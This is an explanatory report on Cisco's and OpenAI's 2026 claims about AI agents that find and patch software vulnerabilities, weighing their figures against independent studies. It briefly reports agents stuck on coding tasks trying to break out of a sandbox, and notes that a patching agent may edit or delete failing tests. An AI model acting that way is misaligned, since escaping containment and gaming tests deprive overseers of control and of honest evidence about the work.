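# Cisco and OpenAI on AI agents in cyber defence: the claims of June 2026 and the evidence for them

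## What did Cisco and OpenAI say in June 2026?

Cyber defence is the work of keeping intruders out of computer systems and limiting the damage when they get in. Much of it is slow and repetitive, such as checking code for mistakes, writing fixes, installing them on thousands of machines and watching for signs of a break-in. During 2026 technology companies handed a growing part of this work to AI agents, which are AI models that carry out a task over many steps, using tools to do things such as run code or change settings. Cisco, the American maker of network equipment and security products, uses these agents on its own software and sells agents to its customers. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, makes some of the models these agents run on.

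On 3 June 2026 the two companies discussed this work at Cisco Live, Cisco's customer conference, in Las Vegas. Jeetu Patel, Cisco's president and chief product officer, appeared with Anthony Grieco, its chief security and trust officer, and Drew Hintz, who leads product security at OpenAI. The moderator was Steve Clayton, Cisco's chief communications officer, according to Reframed's *When your security team has to trust the machine it can’t fully*. So everyone on stage worked for one of the two companies.

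The first press account, BizTech's *AI Could Help Security Teams Move Faster, Say Cisco and OpenAI Leaders* (2026), came two days later. CDW, which resells Cisco equipment, publishes BizTech. Cisco posted a video of the conversation, *Trust in the AI era* (2026), on 24 June. The fullest account is Mitchell's *Cisco and OpenAI outline AI's growing role in cyber defence* (2026), which the trade site ChannelLife US ran on 29 June and its sister site IT Brief New Zealand ran on 30 June. The accounts mostly agree. Where they differ, the speakers' quoted words are a better guide than the reporters' summaries, and in one case below the difference is large.

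### How a flaw becomes an attack

Suppose a wholesaler lets its customers read their invoices on its website, and the web address of each invoice ends in a number. The program checks that the visitor has logged in, but not that the invoice belongs to that visitor. Anyone with an ordinary account can change 1041 to 1042 in the address and read another customer's invoice. The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker could use.

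An attacker who notices this writes a short program that tries every number in turn and saves whatever comes back. The program is an exploit, a working method of using a vulnerability to attack a system. The patch, the change to the software that removes the vulnerability, may be a single line that refuses the request if the visitor doesn't own the invoice. Once that line is running on the wholesaler's server, the server refuses every request from the attacker's program.

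Writing the line is often quicker than getting it installed. If the wholesaler and five hundred other businesses bought the same invoicing software, the vendor can finish the patch in an afternoon, but each customer stays exposed until it installs it. Axios' *Cisco revamps vulnerability disclosures for the AI era* (2026) notes that some systems need a complete reboot to take a patch, and that security teams want to run several tests on others first.

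In security, remediation means everything needed to remove a risk: confirming the flaw, writing and testing the patch, and installing it. The tests usually include a regression test, an automatic check that a change has not broken working software or brought back an old flaw. Here the test would log in as one customer, request another customer's invoice and check that the request is refused. The firm would run it again on every later version. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), published nineteen days after the Las Vegas conversation, conceded that vulnerability reports, "on their own, do not protect anyone", and said that patching had replaced finding flaws as the bottleneck.

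A chatbot that reads the invoicing code might point out the missing check. An agent can also open the files, start a private copy of the website, create two test accounts, request the wrong invoice, see that it arrives, write the missing line and try again. How well it does this depends partly on its harness, the software around a model that gives it roles, tools, limits and checks. The harness determines which files the agent may open, where it may run code, and when a second model or a person must review the result. In Cisco's blog post of 2 June, Grieco gave the harness more credit than the model: "The model is the accelerant; the harness is the engine." OpenAI's *Frontier AI for cyber defenders* also uses the word, describing Codex, the company's coding agent, as an "agentic harness".

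If an attack comes before the patch, defence falls to the security operations centre, the team and tools that watch an organisation's systems for attacks and respond to them. An analyst there might see one account fetch four thousand invoices in a minute and have to decide whether this is theft or an accountant's careless export, then block the account or leave it alone. Sorting alerts by whether they are real and how urgent they are is called triage, and it takes up much of a security team's day.

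### The claims

Grieco's opening claim was about scale. Agents, he said, now search for flaws across more code than people could ever read, and his example was Cisco's scan of 1.8 billion lines in eight weeks. (Reframed gives the figure as 1.1 billion. Cisco's blog post, Axios, BizTech and Mitchell all have 1.8 billion, so the lower number is almost certainly a slip.)

He also said that agents help to fix what they find, but accounts differ on how much of that work is automated. Mitchell writes that Cisco has moved its security organisation towards "automatically fixing" vulnerabilities, with AI that generates patches and runs regression tests. Reframed says that automated pipelines begin remediation without a human starting them. BizTech quotes Grieco making a more modest claim. His team uses the models "in a fully automated, harnessed way" to identify potential vulnerabilities, and then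 the team will "work with product teams to help get them fixed". BizTech adds that in some cases AI systems propose code fixes that developers can review. On that reading, the models search automatically, but the teams work together on repairs and a person still decides what goes into the product. This is much easier to believe than the other two accounts, and it is the version that Grieco's quoted words support.

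Cisco presents the recorded conversation as one about security teams using AI agents to move at "machine speed". A figure supports that claim for finding bugs, but there is very little evidence for it when applied to attacks in progress, less than for anything else the two companies said about the present. Hintz argued that AI can automate threat detection and incident response at a scale beyond any human team, and Grieco described a future in which agents watch systems continuously, notice anomalies and respond on their own. In the published accounts, neither man gave a response time, a count of attacks stopped or an example of an agent that had stopped one.

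Much of the conversation was about trust. Patel called distrust one of the biggest difficulties people have with agents, since nobody gives real work to a system they doubt. Hintz argued that good security controls, despite their reputation for slowing things down, speed agents up, because an organisation that trusts its guardrails will let an agent take more actions and reach more systems. He meant both limits trained into the model and limits that ordinary software enforces around it. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on whether the guardrails deserve that trust. Hintz himself said that agents stuck on a coding task had been seen trying to break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach.

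Both security chiefs expected AI systems to supervise other AI systems. Hintz described a reviewing model at OpenAI that decides whether an agent's proposed action may go ahead, so engineers don't have to approve each one. Grieco said Cisco encourages its agents to check one another's output instead of assuming it is correct.

Hintz predicted that within three years every person and organisation would have "cybersecurity experts in a machine" to look after their security. He gave the example of his children's school, which attackers had compromised about a year before. A school district cannot hire the engineers that a large technology company can, but he expected agents to give schools, local governments and small businesses the same level of protection. Patel added that large companies have a stake in this too, because a supply chain is only as secure as its weakest supplier. The three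 years end in mid-2029, so evidence from 2026 can show only whether things are moving in the direction Hintz predicted.

Hintz also made the strongest claim. Most people may avoid agents because they distrust them, he said, but those who do not become skilled in using them "will inherently be less secure". Mitchell's summary adds a condition. Institutions that delay may face greater exposure if attackers adopt AI faster than they do. An organisation that waits is worse off only if agents help attackers more than its existing defences can withstand, and only if the agents it would have adopted bring less risk than they remove. On the risk from agents, Reframed argues that an organisation that cannot audit what its agents did, and why, gains "capability without control". OpenAI continued to press its case in August, when its president, Greg Brockman, urged security teams to automate more of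 their work in the coming months, as Ticong (2026) reported in *OpenAI Says Cyber Defenders Need to Move at ‘Turbo Speed’*.

Two smaller arguments bear on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. Hintz said AI providers can spot malicious users of frontier models (the most capable general models at a given time) and cut them off before they attack again. Providers can do this only on their own services, so it doesn't stop attackers from using open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. The executives also said AI makes custom security controls cheap to build, so an organisation can replace one broad policy with rules fitted to each user, system and application.

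### What the speakers warned about

According to BizTech, security leaders from both companies said that even with AI agents, organisations still need multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password), network segmentation (dividing a network so that an intruder in one part cannot reach the rest) and patch management. They accepted that AI speeds up attack as well as defence, and that organisations that neglect these basics may become more vulnerable than before.

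Security specialists outside the two companies had made a related point when OpenAI launched its security programme in May. Doug Merritt, who runs the cloud security company Aviatrix, told CyberScoop (*Daybreak is OpenAI's answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity*) that the damage from a breach depends on how far a compromised identity can move before anyone notices, and that no patching tool changes this. Jared Atkinson of SpecterOps said that most organisations still struggle to see the paths from a first foothold to their critical systems. Both men sell products for the problem they describe, but they are right that finding bugs faster does not fix stolen passwords or badly divided networks. The speakers effectively admit this in their own list of basics.

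Grieco's main worry was that some organisations will adopt AI defences quickly and others will not, a gap he called "the thing that we've got to collectively focus on". Mitchell and BizTech give different versions of what he said next. A better outcome becomes more likely "the broader that we get the adoption" in Mitchell's version, and "the more we're leading the adoption" in BizTech's. Mitchell's version fits the rest of what Grieco said far better.

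Mitchell reports that the executives called human oversight central to safe deployment, and in Reframed's account Grieco and Hintz most feared adoption without the means to supervise. Yet both men also wanted people to approve fewer individual actions. The two positions are compatible if people set the rules and check samples of the work while software handles individual decisions, which seems to be roughly what they meant. Grieco had put the general principle more firmly a month earlier, in a statement for OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026): "speed cannot be traded for trust." He also told the Las Vegas audience that before employees may use an outside AI model, Cisco examines how the provider stores data, who can see it and whether the provider trains on it. He said Cisco also matches particular models to particular jobs.

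### What the companies sell each other

Cisco and OpenAI were partners well before the conversation. BizTech's *Cisco Live ! 2025* (2025) reported that they were working together in the consortium behind Stargate UAE, a data-centre project in the United Arab Emirates. In May 2026 OpenAI launched Daybreak, a programme that combines its models with Codex to help organisations find and patch vulnerabilities, with Cisco as a launch partner. Grieco's statement about speed and trust comes from that month's publicity, in which he also called frontier models "a powerful force multiplier for defenders".

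Cisco's engineers were already using Codex across several business units, according to a customer story that OpenAI (2026) published on 27 May, a week before the conversation. Codex wrote most of AI Defense, a Cisco product that protects companies' AI systems, and Cisco had access to GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, a version of OpenAI's model for approved defenders. OpenAI credits Codex with more than 95% of "new AI features", a saving of over 1,500 engineering hours a month, and a 10- to 15-fold rise in the rate at which one Cisco system repairs defects in large C and C++ programs.

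Those figures come from a sales document, which doesn't give the number of defects before and after or say how many of the repairs kept working. The defects include all kinds of bugs, not just security flaws, and the 95% covers only new AI features, not all of Cisco's software. The document is good evidence that Cisco relies on Codex, but weak evidence of how well Codex fixes vulnerabilities.

On 2 June, the day before the conversation, Cisco announced a range of products that closely matched its themes. The main one was Cloud Control, a platform on which people and AI agents run networks together, with Codex built into the part where customers make their own applications. The press release also covered additions to Cisco's agent-run security operations centre, a wider release of Live Protect, which shields Cisco equipment until a permanent patch is in place, and a paid service for customers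 worried about frontier models. In it, Cisco (2026) called itself a "charter member" of Daybreak and of Project Glasswing, the equivalent programme at OpenAI's rival Anthropic. Cisco has tested its scanning method on six frontier models, so it has less reason to flatter OpenAI in particular than to promote AI defence in general. It has plenty of reason to promote AI defence because it sells products for it, and its web page offering the conversation, *Trust in the AI era*, also invites visitors to find out how ready their network is for AI-era threats.

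Cisco and OpenAI worked more closely together afterwards. On 22 June OpenAI named Cisco among the first members of its Daybreak Cyber Partner Program, which lets security companies use OpenAI's model in the products they sell. SpecterOps, whose technology chief had expressed caution in May, was on the same list. On 23 November the two companies launched Shirudo, which Cisco (2026) described as an open-source effort to make infrastructure able to defend itself. According to Business Quarter's *Cisco and OpenAI develop automated cyber defences* (2026), Shirudo is meant to protect running Linux systems temporarily while their owners prepare and install permanent updates. OpenAI had renamed the partner programme by early December. OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* reports that Cisco is testing OpenAI's security models in AI Defense, where they look for hidden threats in the add-on skills and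 tool connections that customers give to their own agents.

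## How do AI agents search billions of lines of code for flaws?

Anyone with access to a frontier model can give it a folder of code and ask it to "find the bugs". Cisco's *An Open Specification for Agentic Security Evaluation* describes the usual result as a long list that mixes sharp observations with invented flaws, and gives no sign of what the model missed or when to stop looking. It warns of "fluent, confident, plausible vulnerability claims", a phrase quoted in Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). The false claims are as well written as the true ones, so the quality of the writing doesn't help a reader tell them apart.

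One problem is false positives, which are reported flaws that turn out not to be real. Models report harmless code that looks like a known flaw. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026) tested five set-ups of Anthropic's Claude models on ten small JavaScript programs. One program contained a function that inserted a visitor's text into a database query, which normally lets an attacker send their own commands to the database (SQL injection). This function only wrote the query to a log and returned an empty list, so there was no database to attack. The models still reported SQL injection in all 25 runs on that program.

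The list also changes from one run to the next, so two developers who scan the same code on the same day can get noticeably different results. Tal and colleagues ran every set-up five times on each program with the same instructions, then compared the reports with the findings of Snyk's own scanner. Of 161 distinct reports that matched none of the scanner's findings, 80 appeared in only one of the five runs, while 134 of the 158 matching reports appeared in all five. Snyk concedes that one of the unmatched reports was probably a real flaw its scanner had missed. Because Snyk sells that scanner, the study can't show which tool is more accurate, but the variation between runs is hard to dispute.

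Models also skip code without reporting it. Semgrep's *3.5x more true positives* (2026), from another seller of scanning tools, describes an engineer who fixes everything on a model's convincing list, then learns from a human tester of more flaws, all in parts of the service that the model never flagged. Semgrep says that models working alone miss up to 90% of endpoints, the addresses where a web service accepts requests, but that figure is a worst case and the company sells a remedy.

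### One flaw and eight roles

Cisco's remedy is the Foundry Security Spec, a published design for a harness that divides the search among agents with separate jobs. One press account says Cisco released it at the Las Vegas conference, but Axios had quoted from it on 14 May, almost three weeks earlier.

Cisco published the specification rather than its own code, which is so closely tied to its internal systems that it would be useless elsewhere. The specification has eight core roles, five extension roles and about 130 requirements, each with a reason attached. A second document, the "constitution", sets out eleven principles, each based on a failure that Cisco's own team had to diagnose and fix. A security team gives these documents to a coding agent such as Codex or Claude Code, which builds a system to fit that team's software. Cisco's announcement names the eight core roles without defining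 each one, so the division of labour in the following example is partly inferred from the names.

Suppose the vendor of the invoicing software has added the missing ownership check to its invoice page. A year later, a developer adds a button that downloads an invoice as a PDF but forgets to include the check. Any customer can again read any other customer's invoices, this time by downloading them. The vendor now has its agents search the product's entire two million lines of code.

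The Orchestrator starts the evaluation, hands out tasks and tracks the budget. The Indexer reads the files and builds a searchable list of functions that records where the program uses each one. The Cartographer uses this list to map which addresses accept requests from outside, where the program checks logins, and where it keeps customer data. The PDF download appears on the map as a path from any logged-in customer to the store of invoices.

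The Detector applies written rules to every function and sends out exploratory agents to look for problems that no rule describes. If no rule covers this case, an exploratory agent could compare the download function with the invoice page, notice that only the page checks who owns the invoice, and file a finding.

If another agent has reported the same flaw in different words, the Triager merges the two reports. It ranks the finding near the top because the flaw exposes customers' data. The Validator then tries to prove the flaw on a private copy of the product, where one test customer requests another's invoice as a PDF. The invoice arrives, which confirms the flaw. If another part of the system had refused the request, the finding would have been dropped. A step like this would have removed the SQL injection report in Snyk's test, because there was no database to attack.

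Meanwhile, the Coverage-Guide records which parts of the product the agents have examined and directs them to the rest. Finally, the Reporter writes up the finding for the developers, with the evidence and a record of every step from detection to publication.

Under Cisco's rule, the search stops once the agents have covered a minimum share of the code, chosen by the operator, and the return on further spending has fallen below a set threshold. For example, the vendor might require that agents have examined 95% of functions and that the last $500 of computing produced no confirmed flaw. The spending condition keeps the search from ending while agents are still finding a flaw every few minutes, and the coverage condition keeps it from ending because they are stuck in a part of the code with few flaws while half the product is unread.

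Requiring both conditions is sensible, but neither measures how many flaws remain. If the model can't recognise a certain kind of flaw, the return on spending drops to nothing while every flaw of that kind stays in the code. An operator can therefore use the rule to judge when this particular set-up is no longer worth its cost, but not to certify that the code is free of flaws.

### How a flaw becomes a rule

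The Detector's rules come from Project CodeGuard, a collection that Cisco published before Foundry and later donated to the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group. Cisco first wrote the rules to make AI coding assistants produce safer code, then found that they also worked for reviewing existing code.

When an exploratory agent confirms a flaw that the rules missed, Foundry records a gap, which becomes a new or revised rule. The rule should be general enough to apply to other code. For example, it might say that any function that fetches a record by a number in the request must confirm that the record belongs to the person asking, rather than just that the PDF download must check who owns the invoice. The next scan applies this rule to every function and may find the same mistake in the code for the vendor's credit notes and delivery slips. The rule also goes into the developers' coding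 assistants, so an assistant asked next month to add a button for downloading account statements has the rule available as it writes the code.

Cisco's claim that the next sweep then "catches that whole class on the first pass" is optimistic. A model has to interpret a CodeGuard rule and can get it wrong, whereas a conventional scanner applies its rules the same way every time. Tal and colleagues found that models often reported a representative example of a repeated flaw but failed to list the others. Checking one function at a time should reduce that problem, but Cisco's announcement gives no figures for how well it works.

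There is independent evidence that this kind of written knowledge helps. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested general coding agents on 50 known memory leaks, in which a program reserves memory and never releases it. Many projects reserve and release memory through their own functions, whose names an agent may not recognise. When the researchers supplied a complete list of these functions, the share of leaks found rose from 68% to 90% for Codex and from 80% to 96% for Claude Code. A real security team's list would be less complete, so its gains would probably be smaller.

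Grieco's slogan that the harness is the engine is a stronger claim than this, and the best test of it produced mixed results. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) ran models on a production program whose flaws were not public, once with a bare request to look for vulnerabilities and once with carefully engineered instructions. With the engineered instructions, GLM-5.1, a mid-range open-weight model, went from about 31 confirmed flaws per run to about 72, while GPT-5.5 went from 80 to 86.5, a rise of 8%. Even the bare version kept two parts of the harness, a first pass that selected suspicious files and a second that rechecked the findings, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of a whole harness. Still, it suggests that good instructions matter a great deal for weaker models and much less for the frontier models that Cisco used.

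### What Cisco's figures show

Cisco used this method to scan 1.8 billion lines of code in its own products in eight weeks. The code was in more than 25 programming languages, according to Grieco's post of 2 June. Cisco estimates that its security researchers would have needed eight years for the same job, and reports a false positive rate of under 3%.

The agents got through about 32 million lines a day over eight weeks. The claimed speed-up, roughly 52-fold, compares those measured eight weeks with an estimate that researchers would have needed eight years. There is no good reason to doubt the number of lines, but there is reason to doubt the eight years. At that pace the researchers would have covered 225 million lines a year, or about 900,000 every working day. No ordinary team reads code that fast, so the estimate presumably assumes automated tools, a very large team, or people reading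 only a small part of the code. Cisco doesn't say which. *Cisco's Mythos Post Throws Anthropic Under the Bus*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, objects that nobody worked for eight years and that Cisco has not shown how it arrived at the number.

Lines per day is a poor measure of how well an agent searches code, because the agent can skim a file or spend an hour on it and the line count is the same. A later post by Jason Maynard, a field technology chief at Cisco, reports that the Government of Alberta used Claude to review 466 million lines in about 20 hours, around 17 times Cisco's average pace. That difference in pace doesn't show that Alberta's search was as good as Cisco's.

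Cisco doesn't define the 3% figure, but the natural reading is that fewer than 3 in every 100 reported flaws were false. If it meant that agents wrongly flagged 3% of all harmless functions, there would have been millions of false alarms. By contrast, Cisco says traditional scanners often produced one useful finding for every 10,000 warnings. The traditional tools tested by Li and colleagues were also noisy, but less so. For one type of flaw in Java programs, a conventional scanner gave 2,075 warnings and found 6 known flaws, about one for every 350 warnings. Some of its other warnings may have been real too.

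It also matters when Cisco counted. Its post says that AI and human experts together validate each finding, and calls the harness "human-guided", but doesn't say whether the 3% comes from before or after the experts' review. Flyingpenguin takes it for granted that people had already filtered the output. Results elsewhere point the same way:

- Palo Alto Networks, a security company, saw about 30% false positives across its products with three frontier models, Axios reported, although the rate fell as the company taught the models about the code they were searching.
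- Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview produced 23,019 candidate flaws in open-source projects. Outside security firms checked 1,900 of them and found that 9.2% were false, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*.
- Galea Curmi and Wilde, who tried 24 combinations of model and software, had false-report rates from 5.5% to 34.5%, even after each model had rechecked its own findings.

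Cisco's harness may be better than all of these, since it draws on years of notes and test equipment for Cisco's own products. But it is more likely that Cisco counted after its experts had thrown out the bad reports. In that case, the 3% applies only to the reports that reached Cisco's product engineers. Whether a smaller organisation could do the same depends on how much work the experts did first, which is unknown.

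Cisco has not published how many flaws the scan found or how serious they were. It calls the findings "extensive", and the same post directs customers to its new schedule for security releases. A company has good reason to withhold details of flaws it hasn't fixed, but publishing a total would not help attackers. Maynard's post quotes totals from others, such as the 271 issues that Mozilla fixed in one Firefox release.

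Even if Cisco published severity ratings, they would need separate checking. Smith (2026) reports in *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped* that Echo, a software security company, tried to exploit 55 flaws that three models had labelled high or critical. Only 31 deserved the label. Eleven did much less damage than the model had claimed, and the attacks on the other thirteen failed. One of the three models wrote all the test attacks, so some of the thirteen may have been real flaws that it failed to exploit. Maintainers of software that Galea Curmi and Wilde scanned also told them that the models usually rated flaws as more severe than they were.

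### How much do the agents miss?

Cisco's post omits the most important number, the share of flaws that the agents failed to find. A scan could report 100 flaws, be wrong about only 3, and leave another 1,000 in the code. The easy way to get a low false positive rate is to discard every doubtful finding, which can mean missing more real flaws. Galea Curmi and Wilde measured this effect. When models rechecked their own findings, they explicitly rejected 1,232 reports, and a later review judged 680 of those to be true. Many of the 680 were duplicates of reports the models had kept. After accounting for duplicates, the recheck discarded about one real flaw in ten.

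Nobody knows how many flaws a large program contains, so researchers have to estimate what a scan misses. One way is to test the scanner on known flaws. Li and colleagues collected 265 of them. In C and C++ programs, Codex and Claude Code each found about 60%, and about two thirds of their warnings matched no known flaw. In Java programs, Codex found 64% and Claude Code 82%. The agents did much better than conventional scanners, which mostly found less than 15% in Java. But they had trouble with big files. Both missed a leak in a file of more than 17,000 lines because neither had spotted the project's own function for reserving memory. The flaws were already public, so some may have been in the models' training data, which would inflate the results.

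Galea Curmi and Wilde avoided that problem by scanning code with undisclosed flaws and pooling what all 24 set-ups found in two runs each. By coincidence, they also confirmed 265 flaws. The best set-up found 160 of them, or 60.4%. A single run typically found between 68% and 91% of what the same model found in two. 38 flaws, or 14.3%, came from one model only. The true miss rates must be higher, because the pool excludes flaws that every model missed. When the researchers later tried other instructions, they confirmed 65 more defects, including ordinary bugs as well as security flaws, that none of the original runs had found.

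Echo's results look more extreme. Its three models produced 121 distinct findings in three popular open-source libraries. Of these, 100 came from only one model, 20 from two and one from all three. The two studies differ partly because a flaw is far less likely to be found by only one set-up when there are 24 than when there are three. The difference is also partly due to chance, because Echo ran each model only once per project and even a single model's findings vary from run to run. Li and colleagues, by contrast, found that Codex and Claude Code caught many of the same flaws, although their study covered only eight familiar types and Echo's models could report anything.

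Together, the studies suggest that a single scan by one good model misses at least a third of the flaws that current models could collectively find, and that a second model will usually find more. Okta's *Hunting Vulnerabilities Using Frontier Models* (2026) describes how the company, which makes login software, scanned hundreds of its code repositories with four pipelines, each using two models and a different sequence of steps. Different sequences tended to find different types of flaw, so Okta accepted the duplicates and extra triage that came with running all four.

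This bears on Cisco's claim that it no longer has to "pick and choose what to scan". Its agents may well have looked at every product. Cisco tested its method on six frontier models. If it used all six to search all of the code and pooled the results, it probably found many more flaws than any one model would have. But Cisco doesn't say in its post whether it did this, and it gives no results for any of the models.

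### Smaller models for repeated scans

The price of a scan matters because one scan may not be enough, and code needs scanning again whenever it changes. The security company Tenable reports in *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* that a single analyst used $41,700 worth of computing in one month of rigorous testing. Echo paid about $303 to run Claude Mythos on its three libraries, and about $22 for the open-weight GLM-5.3.

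On 21 July 2026, Cisco announced Antares, a family of small models intended as a cheaper tool. They have 350 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), compared with 753 billion for GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model. An organisation can run small models on its own computers, so it doesn't have to send its source code elsewhere. Axios' *Cisco open-sources AI models for bug hunting* (2026) reports that Cisco checks that people who download the two smaller versions are defenders, and is keeping the largest for its own products.

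Antares does a narrower job than Foundry. Given a type of flaw, it finds the files most likely to contain it. For the invoicing software, it would start from a general description of missing permission checks and should return the file that handles PDF downloads. *Antares* (Vijay, Priyanshu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cisco trained the models in two stages. The models first learned from written examples of security reasoning and code searches. They then practised on programs with known flaws, and a scoring program rewarded them for naming the right files.

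Cisco also built the test, which has 500 tasks from 290 real software projects. Each task involves a flaw that the project's developers have since disclosed and patched. The agent gets the code as it stood just before the patch and a general description of the weakness from a public catalogue, with no hint about where to look. It may use up to 15 commands to search and read files, and then submits a list of files. The correct answer is the files that the patch changed.

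The score is 2PR/(P + R), where P (precision) is the share of submitted files that are correct and R (recall) is the share of correct files that the agent submitted. If the flaw is in two files and the agent submits two, one of them correct, then P, R and the score are all 0.5. An agent that submits no correct files scores zero.

On this measure Antares-3B, the largest version, scored 0.223 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.229. Antares took about 15 minutes and less than a dollar's worth of rented computing to finish all 500 tasks. GPT-5.5 took about five hours and cost $141. (SiliconANGLE's *Cisco releases Antares, open-weight small models for locating code vulnerabilities* (2026) gives about an hour for Antares and four and a half for GPT-5.5. The costs agree, but on those times the speed advantage is much smaller.)

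Antares does come close to GPT-5.5 at a tiny fraction of the price, but both do badly on this test. Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) report in *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* that in 38.4% of the tasks, none of the 27 models they tested found anything correct. The rules explain some of this, because an agent gets no credit for finding a different real flaw and can run only 15 commands. Claude Opus 4.6, using its own harness with no command limit, scored 0.284 and cost about $1,658. Project size is the bigger obstacle for Antares. The 1-billion-parameter version scored 0.843 on projects smaller than 100 kilobytes, but even Antares-3B scored below 0.04 on the most complex quarter of the tasks, and software like Cisco's is surely closer to that end.

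Vijay and colleagues tested only code that contained the flaw. The benchmark paper, a month later, also gave the models patched versions of the same projects, where the correct answer was to report nothing.

| System | Score on vulnerable code | Patched projects with nothing reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (extra-high effort) | 0.229 | 27.9% |
| Antares-3B | 0.223 | 3.4% |
| Antares-1B | 0.209 | 0.8% |
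| GLM-5.2 | 0.186 | 58.2% |
| Antares-350M | 0.135 | 1.2% |
| Semgrep (conventional scanner) | 0.086 | 91.2% |

Antares-1B, the better of the two versions that outsiders can download, named suspect files in more than 99% of the projects whose developers had already removed the flaw. A few of those reports could be right, because some of the projects may contain another flaw of the same type, but that can't explain why the figure is so much worse than GLM-5.2's. The training probably explains it, because every practice program contained a flaw and the scoring discouraged the models from answering that there was none.

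Cisco suggests using Antares for automatic checks whenever developers change their code. At these rates, a check that blocked every change with a finding would block almost all changes. Cisco's software leaves blocking off by default and presents the results as candidates for a person to examine. The models are better suited to use after a security advisory, when a team knows the flaw is somewhere in its code and needs to find the file.

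## Can AI agents write fixes that work?

Once the file containing a flaw is known, someone still has to confirm the flaw, work out its cause, change the code, test the change and get the people responsible for the software to accept it. By late 2026 AI agents could do all of these steps quickly except the last. It is harder to establish whether their patches are correct. Companies that sell patching agents tend to count patches written or findings closed. Independent researchers who rechecked patches that had passed testing found that a substantial share were bad.

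### From a confirmed flaw to an accepted patch

The vendor of the invoicing software now has a confirmed flaw, the missing check on PDF downloads. An agent assigned to fix it first reproduces it by repeating the Validator's test on a private copy of the product. The agent saves the steps as a script, which it can rerun to test the patch.

Reproduction goes wrong when the private copy differs from the product that customers use. If the vendor has switched off a login check in the copy to make testing easier, the agent may confirm a flaw that no customer could exploit. Missing a real flaw is worse, and this can happen when the flaw appears only under one customer's settings. It won't show up in a copy with the default settings, and an agent that can't reproduce it may close the report.

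Next the agent looks for the cause, which is in a function that the download shares with the invoice page. That function fetches any invoice by its number, and every developer who uses it has to remember to add the check. An agent that looks no further than the report will repair only the download, and the next developer could still forget the check. A more thorough agent might move the check into the shared function. A careless one might hide the download button from customers who shouldn't use it, although anyone who typed in the button's address could still download the invoice.

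The fix may be one line of code, but there is more than one way to get it wrong. The line should compare the invoice's owner with the account that the server has on record for this login. If it instead uses an account number sent by the visitor's browser, for example, an attacker can change that number as easily as the invoice number.

The agent then reruns its script, expecting a refusal, and runs the product's regression tests. The bad line passes both checks, because the script never changes the account number and the server therefore refuses its request. The flaw appears to be fixed, but an attacker who changes both numbers can still read every invoice.

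A patch can also remove the flaw and break something else. Suppose the software uses the same shared function to email customers their new invoices every night. No customer is logged in when the emails go out, so a strict check in that function refuses every request. If no test covers the nightly emails, the vendor learns of the problem when customers report missing invoices. An agent told to make the tests pass may also edit or delete the failing test, so a sensible harness keeps the tests where the agent can't change them.

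Finally, a maintainer, the person who decides which changes go into a piece of software, reviews the patch. A maintainer who knows about the nightly emails would catch that problem quickly, but one with two hundred other patches to read might approve the patch because the tests passed. Maintainers also reject patches that work, for instance because the patch duplicates code elsewhere in the project or puts the check in the wrong place.

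### Codex Security and the Defense Factory

OpenAI sells a tool, Codex Security, that covers every step before the maintainer's review. The company released a research preview in March 2026 and an updated plugin for Codex on 22 June. OpenAI says the agent starts from the project's threat model, an account of what attackers might want from the software and which parts they can reach. If the project has no threat model, the agent writes one. It then looks for plausible flaws, checks whether the program can reach the faulty code, gathers evidence, writes a patch specific to the flaw and verifies the result.

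The threat model matters for a flaw like the one in the invoicing software. A function that returns an invoice to a logged-in user looks normal unless the reader knows that every customer has a login and that customers must never see each other's records.

Developers can run the plugin on all of their code, part of it or a single commit (one saved change). It also takes in reports of flaws from other scanners, security advisories and outside researchers, confirms which flaws are real and writes patches for them in bulk. This may be more useful than another scan for an organisation with a long list of known flaws and too few engineers.

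People still decide which findings to investigate, which changes to apply and what information to share. This fits the modest version of Grieco's claim in Las Vegas, but not the version in which Cisco's systems fix vulnerabilities automatically.

Between March and June, Codex Security scanned more than 30 million commits in over 30,000 codebases. Human reviewers marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed, and OpenAI says that over 500,000 more "have automatically been determined to be fixed". OpenAI doesn't explain how the software determined this. One simple method would be to rescan the code and check whether the finding is gone, but Snyk's experiment showed that language models' findings vary between runs on identical code, so a finding may disappear by chance. It may also disappear because a developer deleted the feature.

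The 70,000 fixes are better evidence, since a person looked at each one. But OpenAI doesn't say how many of them Codex wrote and how many a developer wrote after reading Codex's report, or how many patches reviewers rejected. The figures show that a great many organisations use the tool and that people act on what it reports, but they provide almost no information about the quality of its patches.

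On 12 November OpenAI presented two additions to Daybreak, according to Le Monde Informatique's *OpenAI enrichit Daybreak de deux outils d’IA pour traquer les failles* (2026). Daybreak Red Team automates red teaming, in which an organisation attacks its own systems to find weaknesses. Daybreak Defense Factory is meant to speed up the preparation of patches. OpenAI had described the approach behind Defense Factory in early September, in *Daybreak for frontline defenders*, as "a continuous, agent-first operation" that builds on the security tools an organisation already has.

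The approach connects systems that usually need a person to carry information between them. A typical company keeps its code, its scanner's warnings and its list of jobs for developers in separate systems. OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* names GitHub, Semgrep and Jira among the products that agents could use in these roles, and describes the Defense Factory as "the glue" between such tools. For the vendor of the invoicing software, one agent might pick up the scanner's warning about the PDF download and check it in a fresh copy of the product. Another might write and test the patch, then attach it with the evidence to a job on the developers' list.

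*Defense Factory*, OpenAI's guide to building one, adds that agents follow procedures written as reusable skills, and that they investigate findings and prepare tested fixes for review in isolated environments. Teams then automate more of the process step by step. Setting up the isolated environments is probably the hardest part for most organisations. An agent can't confirm a flaw or test a patch in software that nobody knows how to start on a clean machine, and plenty of old business software is like that.

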